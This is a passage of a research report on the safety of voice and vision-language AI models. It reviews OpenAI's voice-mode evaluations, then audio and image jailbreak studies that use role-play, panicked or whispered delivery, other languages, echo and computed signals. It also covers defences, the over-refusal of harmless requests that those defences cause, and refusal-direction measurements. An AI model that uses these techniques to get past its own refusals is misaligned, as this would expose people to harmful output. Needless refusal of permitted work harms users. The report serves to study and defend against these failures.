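Voice assistants ordinarily face these conditions, because people talk to their phones in kitchens and cars, and they interrupt. The tests behind the 93% used clean, generated speech, and OpenAI acknowledged that background noise, tone of voice and several people talking at once might change the model's behaviour. So the 93% is best read as a result for someone speaking clearly in a quiet room. It is also weak evidence of how the model responds to people who distort sound on purpose, whose methods the next section covers.

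### Can an AI voice change minds?

OpenAI's testers got GPT-4o to repeat false claims aloud and to make up conspiracy theories. Text models do this too, but the testers worried that falsehoods would be more convincing when spoken, especially if the model was told to sound emotional or emphatic.

OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o and humans shifted the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. Some participants listened to an audio clip voiced by GPT-4o or a human, and others had a conversation with GPT-4o or another person. The researchers asked about their preferences again a week later.

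The AI was less persuasive than humans in both formats. Its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. In a second survey a week later, the effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, so almost nothing remained. OpenAI also played participants clips arguing for the other side to undo any lasting influence, but only after the second survey, so those clips can't explain why the effect had faded.

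The two percentages don't show whether GPT-4o persuaded people better with a clip or in conversation, because each is measured against a different human result. If human clips had moved opinion by 10 points on some scale and human conversations by 15, for example, the AI clips would have moved it by 7.8 points and the AI conversations by 9.75. The fading is also only partly reassuring, because people forget human arguments too, and a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election doesn't need its effect to last a week.

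OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice mode a low risk for persuasion, using thresholds it had set in advance. Articles and chatbots written by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than the work of professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put text just over the threshold for medium risk. Because OpenAI rated a model by its highest-risk category, it rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall.

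The study is good evidence about the voice of 2024, but its findings may not hold for later models, which sound more natural and give developers more control over delivery. OpenAI advertises in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) that GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers, can speak calmly, empathetically or in an upbeat tone as the situation requires. This is useful in customer service, but also close to what the testers had worried about. OpenAI's rules forbid developers to use the model for deception and require them to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. By July 2026, OpenAI's risk framework no longer tracked persuasion as a category, and the company's card for GPT-Live contains no new persuasion study.

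### Growing attached to a voice

Another concern is how talking to the same friendly voice every day affects people. During early testing of GPT-4o, some users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods.

OpenAI thought that talking to an AI might help lonely people, but might also reduce their need for human company and harm healthy relationships. It was also concerned that a humanlike voice could lead people to trust the model's factual mistakes. Remembering personal details and completing tasks for the user make a model both more useful and easier to depend on. GPT-4o also lets people interrupt it whenever they like, and OpenAI suggested that users who get used to this might do the same to each other.

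In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for what it calls emotional reliance, in an addendum to the system card of its text model GPT-5. In the test, another language model grades whether a model's answers break the company's rules about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

The test can show that an assistant encouraged a lonely user to rely on it, for instance by telling them that it understands them better than their friends do, but not whether the user became dependent. An assistant could pass on every answer and still leave someone more isolated after six months by being pleasant and always available. Researchers have to follow people over time to find that out. OpenAI announced longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance when it released GPT-Live.

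### Listening while speaking

GPT-4o's voice mode waited for the user to stop before it answered, and it detected the end of a turn by silence. A short pause or a background noise could make it start talking at the wrong moment. GPT-Live keeps listening while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI also reports that it is better at ignoring traffic and nearby conversations.

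This should help with some of the conditions that had weakened GPT-4o's safety, since an interruption is now a normal part of the conversation. But there is still little evidence that it does. Testers tried distorted sound on GPT-Live, and OpenAI reports that its safeguards held up in later rounds of testing. However, the card gives no score for noise, echoes or interruptions, and no published measurement shows whether the weakness acknowledged in 2024 has been fixed.

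The new design also creates situations that don't arise with a turn-based assistant. GPT-Live makes sounds of attention, such as "mhmm" and "yeah", while someone is talking. These are harmless in most conversations, but a person in a manic or psychotic state who is explaining a delusion might hear them as agreement. The harm would then come before the model had given any answer that a test could grade. OpenAI's tests covered psychosis and mania, but its published scores don't separate out these sounds.

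#### Stopping a sentence halfway

Safety checks have to work around the same continuous flow of sound. Older, turn-based systems could tolerate some variation in when audio arrived. In GPT-Live, according to an OpenAI engineering account, any delay can become an audible gap. The system therefore can't easily hold back each phrase until a classifier approves it. A diagram in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows some checks running alongside the audio and others applied to messages turn by turn.

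At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a check that runs alongside the audio would let two or three words through if it took one second, and ten if it took four. Ten words hardly matter in a long set of dangerous instructions, but a cruel remark to someone in distress may do all its harm in that many. This makes the model's own training more important in speech than in a text chat.

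The system can steer the model or cut it off. It can also show sources of help as text on the screen while the call continues, and offer a crisis helpline in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI also runs monitors that can end calls about biological and chemical weapons, and it may deliberately degrade the service for people who keep trying. Parents can switch voice off for their teenagers, and OpenAI may notify them if a linked account shows signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. Products that other companies build on GPT-Realtime-2 have simpler safeguards. OpenAI's classifiers can halt a session, and developers can add their own checks.

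#### Results by category

OpenAI built two new sets of tests for GPT-Live. One uses recordings that users had agreed to share, and the other uses generated speech designed to test difficult cases under each of the company's policies. The table gives the share of safe responses for the previous voice mode and for GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users.

| Category | Users' recordings | Generated speech |
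|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Hate | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 |

Most of the scores rose, some by a lot, but the tests favour the new model. OpenAI built the first set around cases that the old voice mode had not handled well, and aimed the second at areas where it expected the old models to do worst. If two assistants each mishandled five conversations in a hundred, but not the same five, a test made only from the first one's failures would give the first a score of zero and the second a score close to 100%, although they were equally safe. The old model's scores show that OpenAI's sets are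 much less extreme. Even so, the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 for illicit behaviour is better evidence that OpenAI fixed known faults than that voice conversations as a whole became that much safer. OpenAI warns that neither set reflects how often things go wrong in normal use.

Emotional reliance was the exception. On users' recordings, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, even though the test should have favoured the new model. The fall was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, so these recordings are not evidence that GPT-Live-1 got either worse or better. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, scored 0.78, the same as the model it replaced.

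On generated speech, the score for emotional reliance improved from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI says the two sets can differ because generated requests tend to present a clear problem, while real users bring ambiguous situations, long histories and repeated attempts to steer the model. That explanation fits emotional reliance particularly well, since attachment normally builds up over many conversations and each message may look innocent. If it is right, the lower score on real recordings is probably the better guide to how the model treats people who are becoming attached to it. OpenAI describes the failures on real recordings as often subtler and less severe, but still important.

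These scores are for GPT-Live-1, the first version of GPT-Live, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI promises them more control over how their voice agents speak and act. The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users on October 15 and developers in November, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. OpenAI published a separate system card for it.

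The more important change for safety may be that developers can choose which model handles the harder work in the background. If a developer connects another company's model, users get that model's refusals instead of OpenAI's, but hear them in the same friendly voice.

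## 2024 to 2026: jailbreaks through sound

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o refused harmful requests about as reliably in clear, calm speech as in typed text. Researchers have since tested whether a panicked voice, a whisper, another language or an echo can make a model comply with such requests, and whether attackers can exploit these changes.

### What a transcript leaves out

The transcript of someone saying "Tell me how to open this door" is the same whether the speaker is bored or terrified. The recording also contains the speaker's accent, pitch and pace, the echo of the room, background noise and other people talking. It may contain changes too slight for a person to hear. In an end-to-end model, any of this can affect whether the model refuses.

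The simplest attack is to speak a harmful request, either alone or inside a text jailbreak such as a role-play. A transcript filter receives every word, so it should miss only what it would have missed in writing, such as a request disguised as a story. Refusal training can fail on spoken requests that the model would refuse in writing, because spoken words produce different vectors and the model may have learned to refuse only typed requests.

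An attacker can also keep the same words but change how they sound, using a panicked voice, an unusual accent or an echo. Refusal training may not cover this if its examples were all typed or calmly spoken. A transcript filter should do better, since the words are the same, but it fails when the speech recogniser transcribes them incorrectly.

The most technical attack adds a computed signal to the recording, much as attacks on image models alter pixels. The signal may be inaudible or sound like faint noise. A separate speech recogniser can produce a harmless transcript even as the target model responds to the signal, and refusal examples made from ordinary speech do not include such signals. Third parties can use similar techniques to plant instructions in an assistant's audio input, but in the tests below the attacker is the user.

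### Ten open models in one test

Success rates for these attacks were hard to compare because each study chose its own models, requests and number of attempts. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research in May 2026 and tested ten open models, with between 3 and 30 billion weights, in the same way. Each model received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as generated speech, with no text. Another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed well with human graders' verdicts on a sample.

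Three of the attacks changed the wording before a speech generator read it out. One openly told the model to ignore its rules, one used a role-play, and one hid the request among harmless tasks. For the other two attacks, the researchers made 20 versions of each recording and counted a success if any of them worked. In "varied delivery", the versions differed in the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, sex and pace. In "edited sound", the researchers applied ordinary audio processing, such as changing the pitch or adding noise.

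They also tried two defences. VoiceShield is a small classifier, based on the speech recogniser Whisper, that blocks requests it classifies as malicious. The other is a written instruction for the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The table gives average attack success rates and, in the last column, the time to prepare and run each undefended request.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Written instruction | Time |
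|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (harmful request read out) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 s |
| Order to ignore the rules | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 s |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 s |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 s |
| Varied delivery, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 s |
| Edited sound, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 s |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

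Role-play was the most effective attack with a single try, and it works through wording, not sound. Varied delivery has the highest rate in the table, but it had 20 tries. If each of 20 recordings had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

which is almost exactly the measured rate. Real tries aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request in one voice will often refuse it in another. Still, 45.8% doesn't mean that changing the voice works nearly half the time.

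The varied recordings also covered ten languages, and only 283 of the 2,000 were in English. If a model refused a request in English but complied in Korean, the cause may have been the translation rather than the voice.

Results varied widely between models. Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral, complied with 86% of the role-plays and refused only 1% of the harmless requests. The smaller of two MOSS-Audio models complied with 9% of the role-plays but refused 56% of the harmless requests. Qwen3-Omni, the largest model in the test, refused every harmful request in plain speech but complied with 45% of the role-plays.

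#### What the defences cost

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the open orders to ignore the rules, but it had almost no effect on attacks that varied the delivery. The written instruction was much more effective overall. It cut the average success rate across the five attacks from 28.0% to 7.7%, while VoiceShield cut it to 19.0%. But with the instruction, the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Some of these touch on sensitive subjects, such as fiction about drug use, so everyday users would probably see fewer refusals. With Voxtral Small, the instruction also raised the success rate of harmful requests hidden among harmless tasks from 39% to 50%.

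VoiceShield took only about 0.14 seconds per request, and it saved time on many harmful requests because the ones it blocked never reached the larger model. For requests that all ten models answered, the average time rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. With the written instruction, the average was 4.5 seconds, but it covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered, compared with 23 without a defence.

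Feng and colleagues conclude that role-play is the most practical of these attacks, and that varied delivery is better seen as a measure of the worst case. They base this on the time the attacks take, but 75 seconds would do little to deter a determined person. A better reason is that a company can notice repeated attempts, since someone who needs 20 tries may leave up to 19 refused requests in its records. The ten models in the test had no such monitoring.

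### The same words in a panicked voice

*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) tested delivery more cleanly by keeping the words and the speaker the same and varying the prosody (the pitch, rhythm and loudness of speech). It put 95 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024. The model complied with 4 of them when a synthetic voice read them calmly, 28 when the same voice whispered, 32 when it spoke fast, 35 when it sounded angry and 38 when it sounded panicked.

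The voice mattered more than emotional language. Adding urgent, angry or commanding phrases to requests in a flat voice raised the number of successes only to 11. But each style of delivery changed several things at once. The panicked voice, for example, was higher, faster and more varied in pitch than the calm one, so the study doesn't show which change weakened the refusals.

Qian and Li suggest that emotional speech may be rare in safety training, or that the model may treat distress as a sign that someone needs help at once. The results by subject fit the second idea. The model complied with 10 of 15 requests about self-harm in at least one of six deliveries, but with only 4 of 14 about hate speech. This is worrying because a person in real distress would sound like this without trying to attack anything. The researchers also found that emotional recordings moved the model's internal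 vectors away from the pattern typical of a refusal, which is consistent with either explanation.

In a small check with human voices, three people each recorded 20 requests while trying to sound panicked. Of the 60 recordings, 25 succeeded, which is close to the rate for the synthetic panicked voice. But without a rate for the same people speaking calmly, the check doesn't show how much the panicked tone contributed.

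### Languages and accents

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested five open models with 520 harmful requests in six languages. Averaged over all six, audio attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often as text attacks (6.2% against 3.9%). In English, audio did slightly worse than text (2.0% against 2.4%). The abstract says that audio attacks in several languages succeeded 3.1 times as often as text attacks, but that figure is for German alone (12.3% against 3.9%).

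Adding one kind of reverberation raised the average jailbreak success rate for audio from 6.2% to 33.6%, a much larger effect than switching from text to speech. With the reverberation, the rate was 17.6% in English and 41.6% in German. Roh and colleagues think distortion had a larger effect in languages other than English because the models had less training data and less safety training for them.

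Their results for accents are harder to interpret. Without added effects, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with voices built from accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean English, and 11.4% of the time with voices built for another language, such as Korean or Arabic, and made to read English. These mismatched voices may contain flaws that no human speaker has, so the higher figure is weak evidence about people who speak English as a second language. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that non-US accents tended to make attacks more successful.

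The best evidence from human speakers suggests that language affects safety more than accent does. In *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), 52 researchers recorded requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up question. Other requests were entirely typed and came with silence or background noise. Eight models gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages. These are all widely spoken European languages, and the gap may be larger for languages with less training data. A non-native accent in English had a negligible or statistically insignificant effect on five of the eight models.

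Developers seldom publish tests that would reveal such gaps. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 models that follow spoken instructions and found safety tests in a language other than English for only three.

### How commercial models do

Many of the high rates come from small open models that researchers ran without a company's classifiers or account monitoring, so these rates may be poor evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini. The commercial models tested through developer interfaces complied less often, as the table shows. Qian and Li tested the two models from 2024, and Savoldi and colleagues tested the three from 2026.

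| Model | Plain harmful requests | Same words, six deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio preview (2024) | 2.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 2.3–3.4% | 21.2% |
| GPT-realtime-2 (2026) | 1.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 2.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview (2026) | 3.1% | not tested |

The last column counts a success if any of the six deliveries worked. By the same measure, Qwen2-Audio's rate was 46.3%. The newer models' figures come from a different set of requests, about a third of which concern stereotypes, so they don't show how much commercial models improved between 2024 and 2026. In *RedVox*, open models gave unsafe answers to between 3.4% and 21.9% of requests, which puts the best of them close to Gemini. In 9.9% of cases, GPT-realtime-2's answer was harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

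Some attacks that work on an open model fail on a commercial one. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports that distracting sounds made text jailbreaks more effective against Qwen2-Audio but had no effect on Gemini. In *JALMBench*, Peng and colleagues tested 12 models on text jailbreaks read aloud, and GPT-4o's audio model was among the most robust.

Commercial models are still vulnerable to audio jailbreaks. In October 2025, Kumar and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's audio model and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro mostly resisted general harmful requests, but often answered requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers when the audio was altered in simple ways. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that requests framed as stories succeeded more often in speech than in text on GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not on the open model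 Qwen2.5-Omni.

The objection is therefore right about the size of the risk, but commercial models share the weakness. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, changing the delivery raised a low jailbreak rate at least sixfold, although part of that increase came from allowing six tries. The results for open models matter most to companies that build voice products on them. They matter less for determined individuals, who can retrain such a model to refuse less instead of crafting a recording.

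#### A high rate that is mostly about words

AdvWave had the highest average success rate of the attacks in *JALMBench*, at 96.2% across the 12 models. AdvWave can compute an attack from a model's gradients, but Peng and colleagues used a version in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the request, because it worked better. The result is therefore evidence about repeated rewording and provides little evidence about computed signals.

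Without any attack, the same 12 models complied with 21.5% of harmful requests in speech and 17.0% in text. This difference is much smaller than the difference between a plain request and a good attack.

### Defences and what they miss

A transcript filter is the easiest defence to add, since developers already have text classifiers. It can't detect a gunshot or a scream, or identify who is speaking. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) point out in *AudioGuard* that some content is harmful only in combination with a voice. For example, a false claim about an election becomes more serious in a clone of a politician's voice.

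Kang and colleagues built a filter, also called AudioGuard, that examines the sound and the transcript separately. One part gives each sound cue k a score s_k, and the other gives each kind of harmful content l a score c_l. A rule can then block a recording when both scores reach their thresholds:

s_k ≥ τ_k and c_l ≥ τ_l

If both thresholds are 0.7, the system would block a recording that scores 0.9 for a politician's voice and 0.8 for misinformation, but it would allow the same voice reading a weather forecast. A company can change such a rule without retraining either part.

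Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with large audio models prompted to act as judges. A verdict counted as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the content. On their own test of risky combinations of voice and words, AudioGuard was right 83.2% of the time, Gemini 3 35.7% and GPT-Audio 28.9%. On four sets of recordings from other researchers, AudioGuard's lead over the better of these two judges was 1 to 6 percentage points. These smaller leads are probably the better guide, since Kang and colleagues designed AudioGuard and their own test around the same list of risks. They also left out harmful recordings that an ordinary transcript filter had caught, so their test can't show how often such a filter fails in normal use.

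AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio, though it ran on a local machine and the others ran over the internet. An audio classifier can still miss harmful requests delivered in a way it doesn't recognise, as VoiceShield did.

#### Training on speech

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful speech. Feng and colleagues describe several such experiments. One trained a model on harmful recordings with computed changes. Another generated artificial vectors to replace harmful audio, so no recordings were needed. A third was designed to strengthen refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests.

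This approach adds no separate check to a live conversation, but it is expensive, and the developer has to anticipate how people will sound. Qian and Li recommend training and testing with the same words in many deliveries, which would at least cover panic and whispering. The approach also needs people who are willing to record harmful requests in their own voices. Half of the participants in *RedVox* did not agree to have their recordings released publicly, and some feared that others might hear their voice out of context and link them to the content.

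#### Cleaning up the signal

Clean-up methods alter the recording before the model receives it, for instance by adding noise or compressing it, to destroy an attacker's computed signal while keeping the words intelligible. One variant adds its own computed sound to make refusals more likely. Clean-up can do little against role-play attacks, because the harmful request is in the words it is meant to preserve.

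Compression and similar processing don't reliably stop attacks that use computed signals either. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that they barely reduced the success of one such attack. Adding noise worked better in a small trial by Qian and Li, although their attack contained no computed signal. The noise cut the success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 46.3% to 14.7%, but the model then wrongly refused 8.4% of harmless emotional requests. The noise may have worked by masking some of the emotion or making the speech harder to understand.

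Qian and Li's own defence checks the words, looks for unusual delivery and checks the model's response. In the same trial, its full version cut the attack success rate to 3.2% and wrongly refused 2.0% of the harmless requests. When attackers adapted to the defence, their success rate rose to between 10% and 15%.

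## 2024 to 2026: why safety training in text carries over only in part

GPT-4o gave safe answers to 95% of typed requests and 93% of spoken ones, so its refusals carried over to clear speech almost completely. The Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, by contrast, refused most typed questions but answered most of them when FigStep put them into a picture. Researchers have proposed four explanations for such failures:

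- Safety training used mostly text.
- Images and sounds produce internal states that this training never covered.
- Learning to see or hear damages refusals that the model already had.
- The model recognises the harm but does not connect it with refusing.

All four could be true at once. They matter in practice because they point to different repairs.

### Measuring refusal inside a model

Most of the evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A language model passes its tokens through layers, often about 30, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. The vector for the last token of the prompt is especially informative, because the model uses it to compute the first word of its answer.

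In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in text models depends largely on a single direction among these vectors. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, compute this refusal direction from harmful typed requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. They average the last-token vectors of each group at one layer and subtract:

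r = μ_refused − μ_accepted

Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length 1. The refusal signal of any input with vector h is h · r̂, which measures how far h lies in the direction of r̂.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that the averages were (4, 3) for refused requests and (1, −1) for accepted ones. Then r = (3, 4) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average refused request has a signal of 4.8, and the average accepted request has −0.2. A typed harmful request at (5, 2) has a signal of 4.6, so the model would probably refuse it. If attaching a picture moves the request to (3, −1), the signal drops to 1.0, much closer to the accepted group. The shift is

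Δ = (h_with picture − h_text only) · r̂ = 1.0 − 4.6 = −3.6

*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a measure of this kind to estimate how far a picture moves a request from "refuse" towards "answer".

A signal can correlate with refusals without causing them, so researchers also test for causation. They remove the part of h that lies along r̂ and check whether the model stops refusing, or add more of it and check whether the model starts. They repeat the test with a random direction because any large disturbance might change the answer.

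### Safety data were mostly text

If models learned to refuse from text, their refusals should depend on the language model and respond mainly to words. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested the first part of this prediction on five models that attach a speech encoder to a text model. They used 588 harmful requests in a synthetic voice, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject, and compared how likely the answer was to open with a refusal ("Sorry") or with compliance ("Sure"):

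G = ln(probability of a refusal opening / probability of a compliant opening)

For harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85, meaning a refusal opening was more than 900 times as likely. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of 28 in the language model lowered G to −0.25, or roughly even odds. Removing the corresponding direction where sound enters the language model changed G by only 0.013. The largest effects in the other four models were also in the middle or later layers of the language model.

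Foo and Lee then computed a direction from typed requests and removed it while Qwen2.5-Omni was processing speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech, so the model seems to use much the same mechanism for text and speech. But every recording was a text read aloud word for word, and the model may simply form an internal transcript.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten vision-language models for individual neurons that cause refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model for typed requests, but at most nine for harmful images. Suppressing the text neurons cut the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, while suppressing the image neurons changed it by about one point.

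The models also refused more often when harm was written than when it was pictured. When asked to list the steps of the activity shown in an image, InternVL3.5-8B refused for 57.8% of harmful images and 89.2% of images that contained harmful text.

These experiments show where refusals are located in a model, but none varied the share of text in the safety data, so they can't show that this share is the cause. If it were the whole cause, models should always behave better in text, but *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences in opposite directions. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to speech than to text, and the reverse was true of Alibaba's Qwen2 audio model.

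### Images and sounds land outside the trained region

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that adding an image shifts a model's activations, and that part of this shift makes the model misjudge unsafe requests as safe. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless speech are distributed very differently from harmful and harmless text, so an activation direction computed from speech does not reliably steer a model toward refusal.

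Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the shift causes the loss of refusals. At all three layers measured in each of five models, harmless pictures and jailbreak pictures shifted the activations in similar directions, so most of the shift came from the presence of a picture rather than its content.

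A test on LLaVA-1.5-7B measured the effect of subtracting the average shift, using 63 requests that the model had refused as text. With jailbreak pictures attached, the model refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the shift raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 15.9%.

This is good evidence that the shift matters in LLaVA, but the size of the effect depends on what counts as a refusal. The figures above come from searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. When another language model judged the answers, the average gain over the 15 cases fell from 41 to 8 percentage points. The judge also counted evasive answers as refusals, and by that standard the models had already refused 81% to 95% of the requests with pictures.

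#### A picture of nothing

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful typed requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with their reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The picture clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. These results count against the idea that images simply move requests out of the region where refusals work, because any image should then weaken refusals.

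Zhang and colleagues used two quantities from signal detection theory to separate strictness from judgement. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

In a version of LLaVA-1.5 without safety training on images, adding a white picture cut the share of harmful requests the model refused (H) from 61.8% to 29.3%, and the share of harmless requests it refused (F) from 20.9% to 4.8%. The model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart (d′) barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.12, but its threshold for refusing (c) rose from 0.25 to 1.10, meaning it became much more willing to answer both.

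Adding a white picture can have opposite effects on two editions of the same model. With the picture, the standard edition of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 77.6% of the harmless requests, up from 50.3% without it. The edition trained to reason before answering refused 27.8%, down from 50.8%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that later training strongly influences whether the picture raises or lowers refusals.

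A photograph had about the same effect as a white picture in most settings, while neutral text of the same length usually did not. In the standard edition of Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers also added the white picture's average shift to the activations of 100 harmless typed requests with no picture, and refusals rose from 44 to 65. The refusal signal changed along with the refusals in only three of five models. In the other two, the picture changed the refusals without changing the signal, so a single direction can't be the whole mechanism.

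Zhang and colleagues say Li and colleagues were wrong to conclude that refusal depends mainly on the typed request and not on the image. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Li and colleagues chose 472 requests that models widely refuse, and a picture can hardly make a model stricter when it already refuses 97% of them. The ten models Li and colleagues tested also did not include LLaVA, Pixtral or MiMo-VL, in which the white picture weakened refusals most. A picture matters most for borderline requests and for models whose refusals are easily weakened.

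### Learning to see or hear weakens old refusals

Developers usually adapt a text model to images or sound by training it further, which can damage what the model learned earlier even if the new data are harmless. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) cites studies in which vision-language models complied with harmful requests more readily than the text models they were built from.

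*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless audio eroded the refusals of Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, while fine-tuning on harmless text left its refusal boundary intact. The study attributes this to sound reaching a region of the model far from the one where it learned to refuse text. If so, poor coverage is also part of the cause. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened the refusal signal, and text did so more.

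Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both started from the text model Qwen2.5-7B, but in tests by Foo and Lee, Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68% of harmful spoken requests while Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them. The difference must come from what their developers did after the text training. This doesn't show that audio training weakened Audio Flamingo 3's refusals, since Alibaba may have given Qwen2.5-Omni extra safety training.

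Three results count against damage as the main cause. The developers of DeSTA2.5, another model that Foo and Lee tested, left its language model unchanged when they added audio input, so the new training could not have harmed it. DeSTA2.5 still failed to refuse 13% of the spoken requests, more than Qwen2.5-Omni, although the two have different text models. Li and colleagues also found the gap between text neurons and visual neurons in models whose developers describe them as multimodal from the start. Most of their ten models still refused more than 90% of the harmful typed requests, so training on images had not erased refusals of plain text.

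### Harm recognised but not refused

A model might detect harmful content but fail to act on it. Foo and Lee found that a simple measurement at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but refusal depended most on much later layers. Removing the direction that carried this distinction lowered G by 0.10 at layer 8 and by 7.10 at layer 16.

Part of this result may come from the harmless requests. Foo and Lee had generated them from templates, so they were easy to recognise by their form. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, still far larger than at layer 8. Later layers may also partly compensate when a direction is missing from one earlier layer.

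D'Incà and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations distinguished harmful images from harmless ones, yet the model refused to caption only 18.2% of the harmful images. Both kinds of image produced activations that pointed towards refusal, which hid the difference between them. When the researchers subtracted the average activation for plain coloured images, harmful images lay on the side of refusal and harmless ones on the side of acceptance. Lee and colleagues likewise found that internal signals can be used to detect harmful requests very accurately even when those signals do not control whether the model refuses.

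Models do sometimes refuse because of harm they see in an image. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, openly harmful pictures raised the refusal signal in the later layers of Qwen3-VL-32B. When the researchers disguised the harmful subject, the signal almost disappeared, which suggests that the model had not perceived the harm. When Li and colleagues asked how to carry out the activity shown in a harmful image, nine of the ten models refused more than half the time, even though the typed question contained nothing harmful.

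These results fit a weak, scattered link better than no link. In Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues found that removing five directions produced most of the measurable effect on text refusals, while the effect for images kept growing until they had removed 50. The text effect in that test was only about 5 percentage points, so the neuron counts are better evidence.

### Training on harmful image requests

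The most direct fix is to train the model on harmful image requests paired with refusals. Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, a dataset for this purpose, in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released with the dataset, one trained with the VLGuard examples and one without. The table gives the share of requests each version refused.

| Requests | Without VLGuard | With VLGuard |
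|---|---|---|
| Harmful, text only | 61.8% | 87.2% |
| Harmful, with white picture | 29.3% | 95.4% |
| Harmless, text only | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| Harmless, with white picture | 4.8% | 71.9% |

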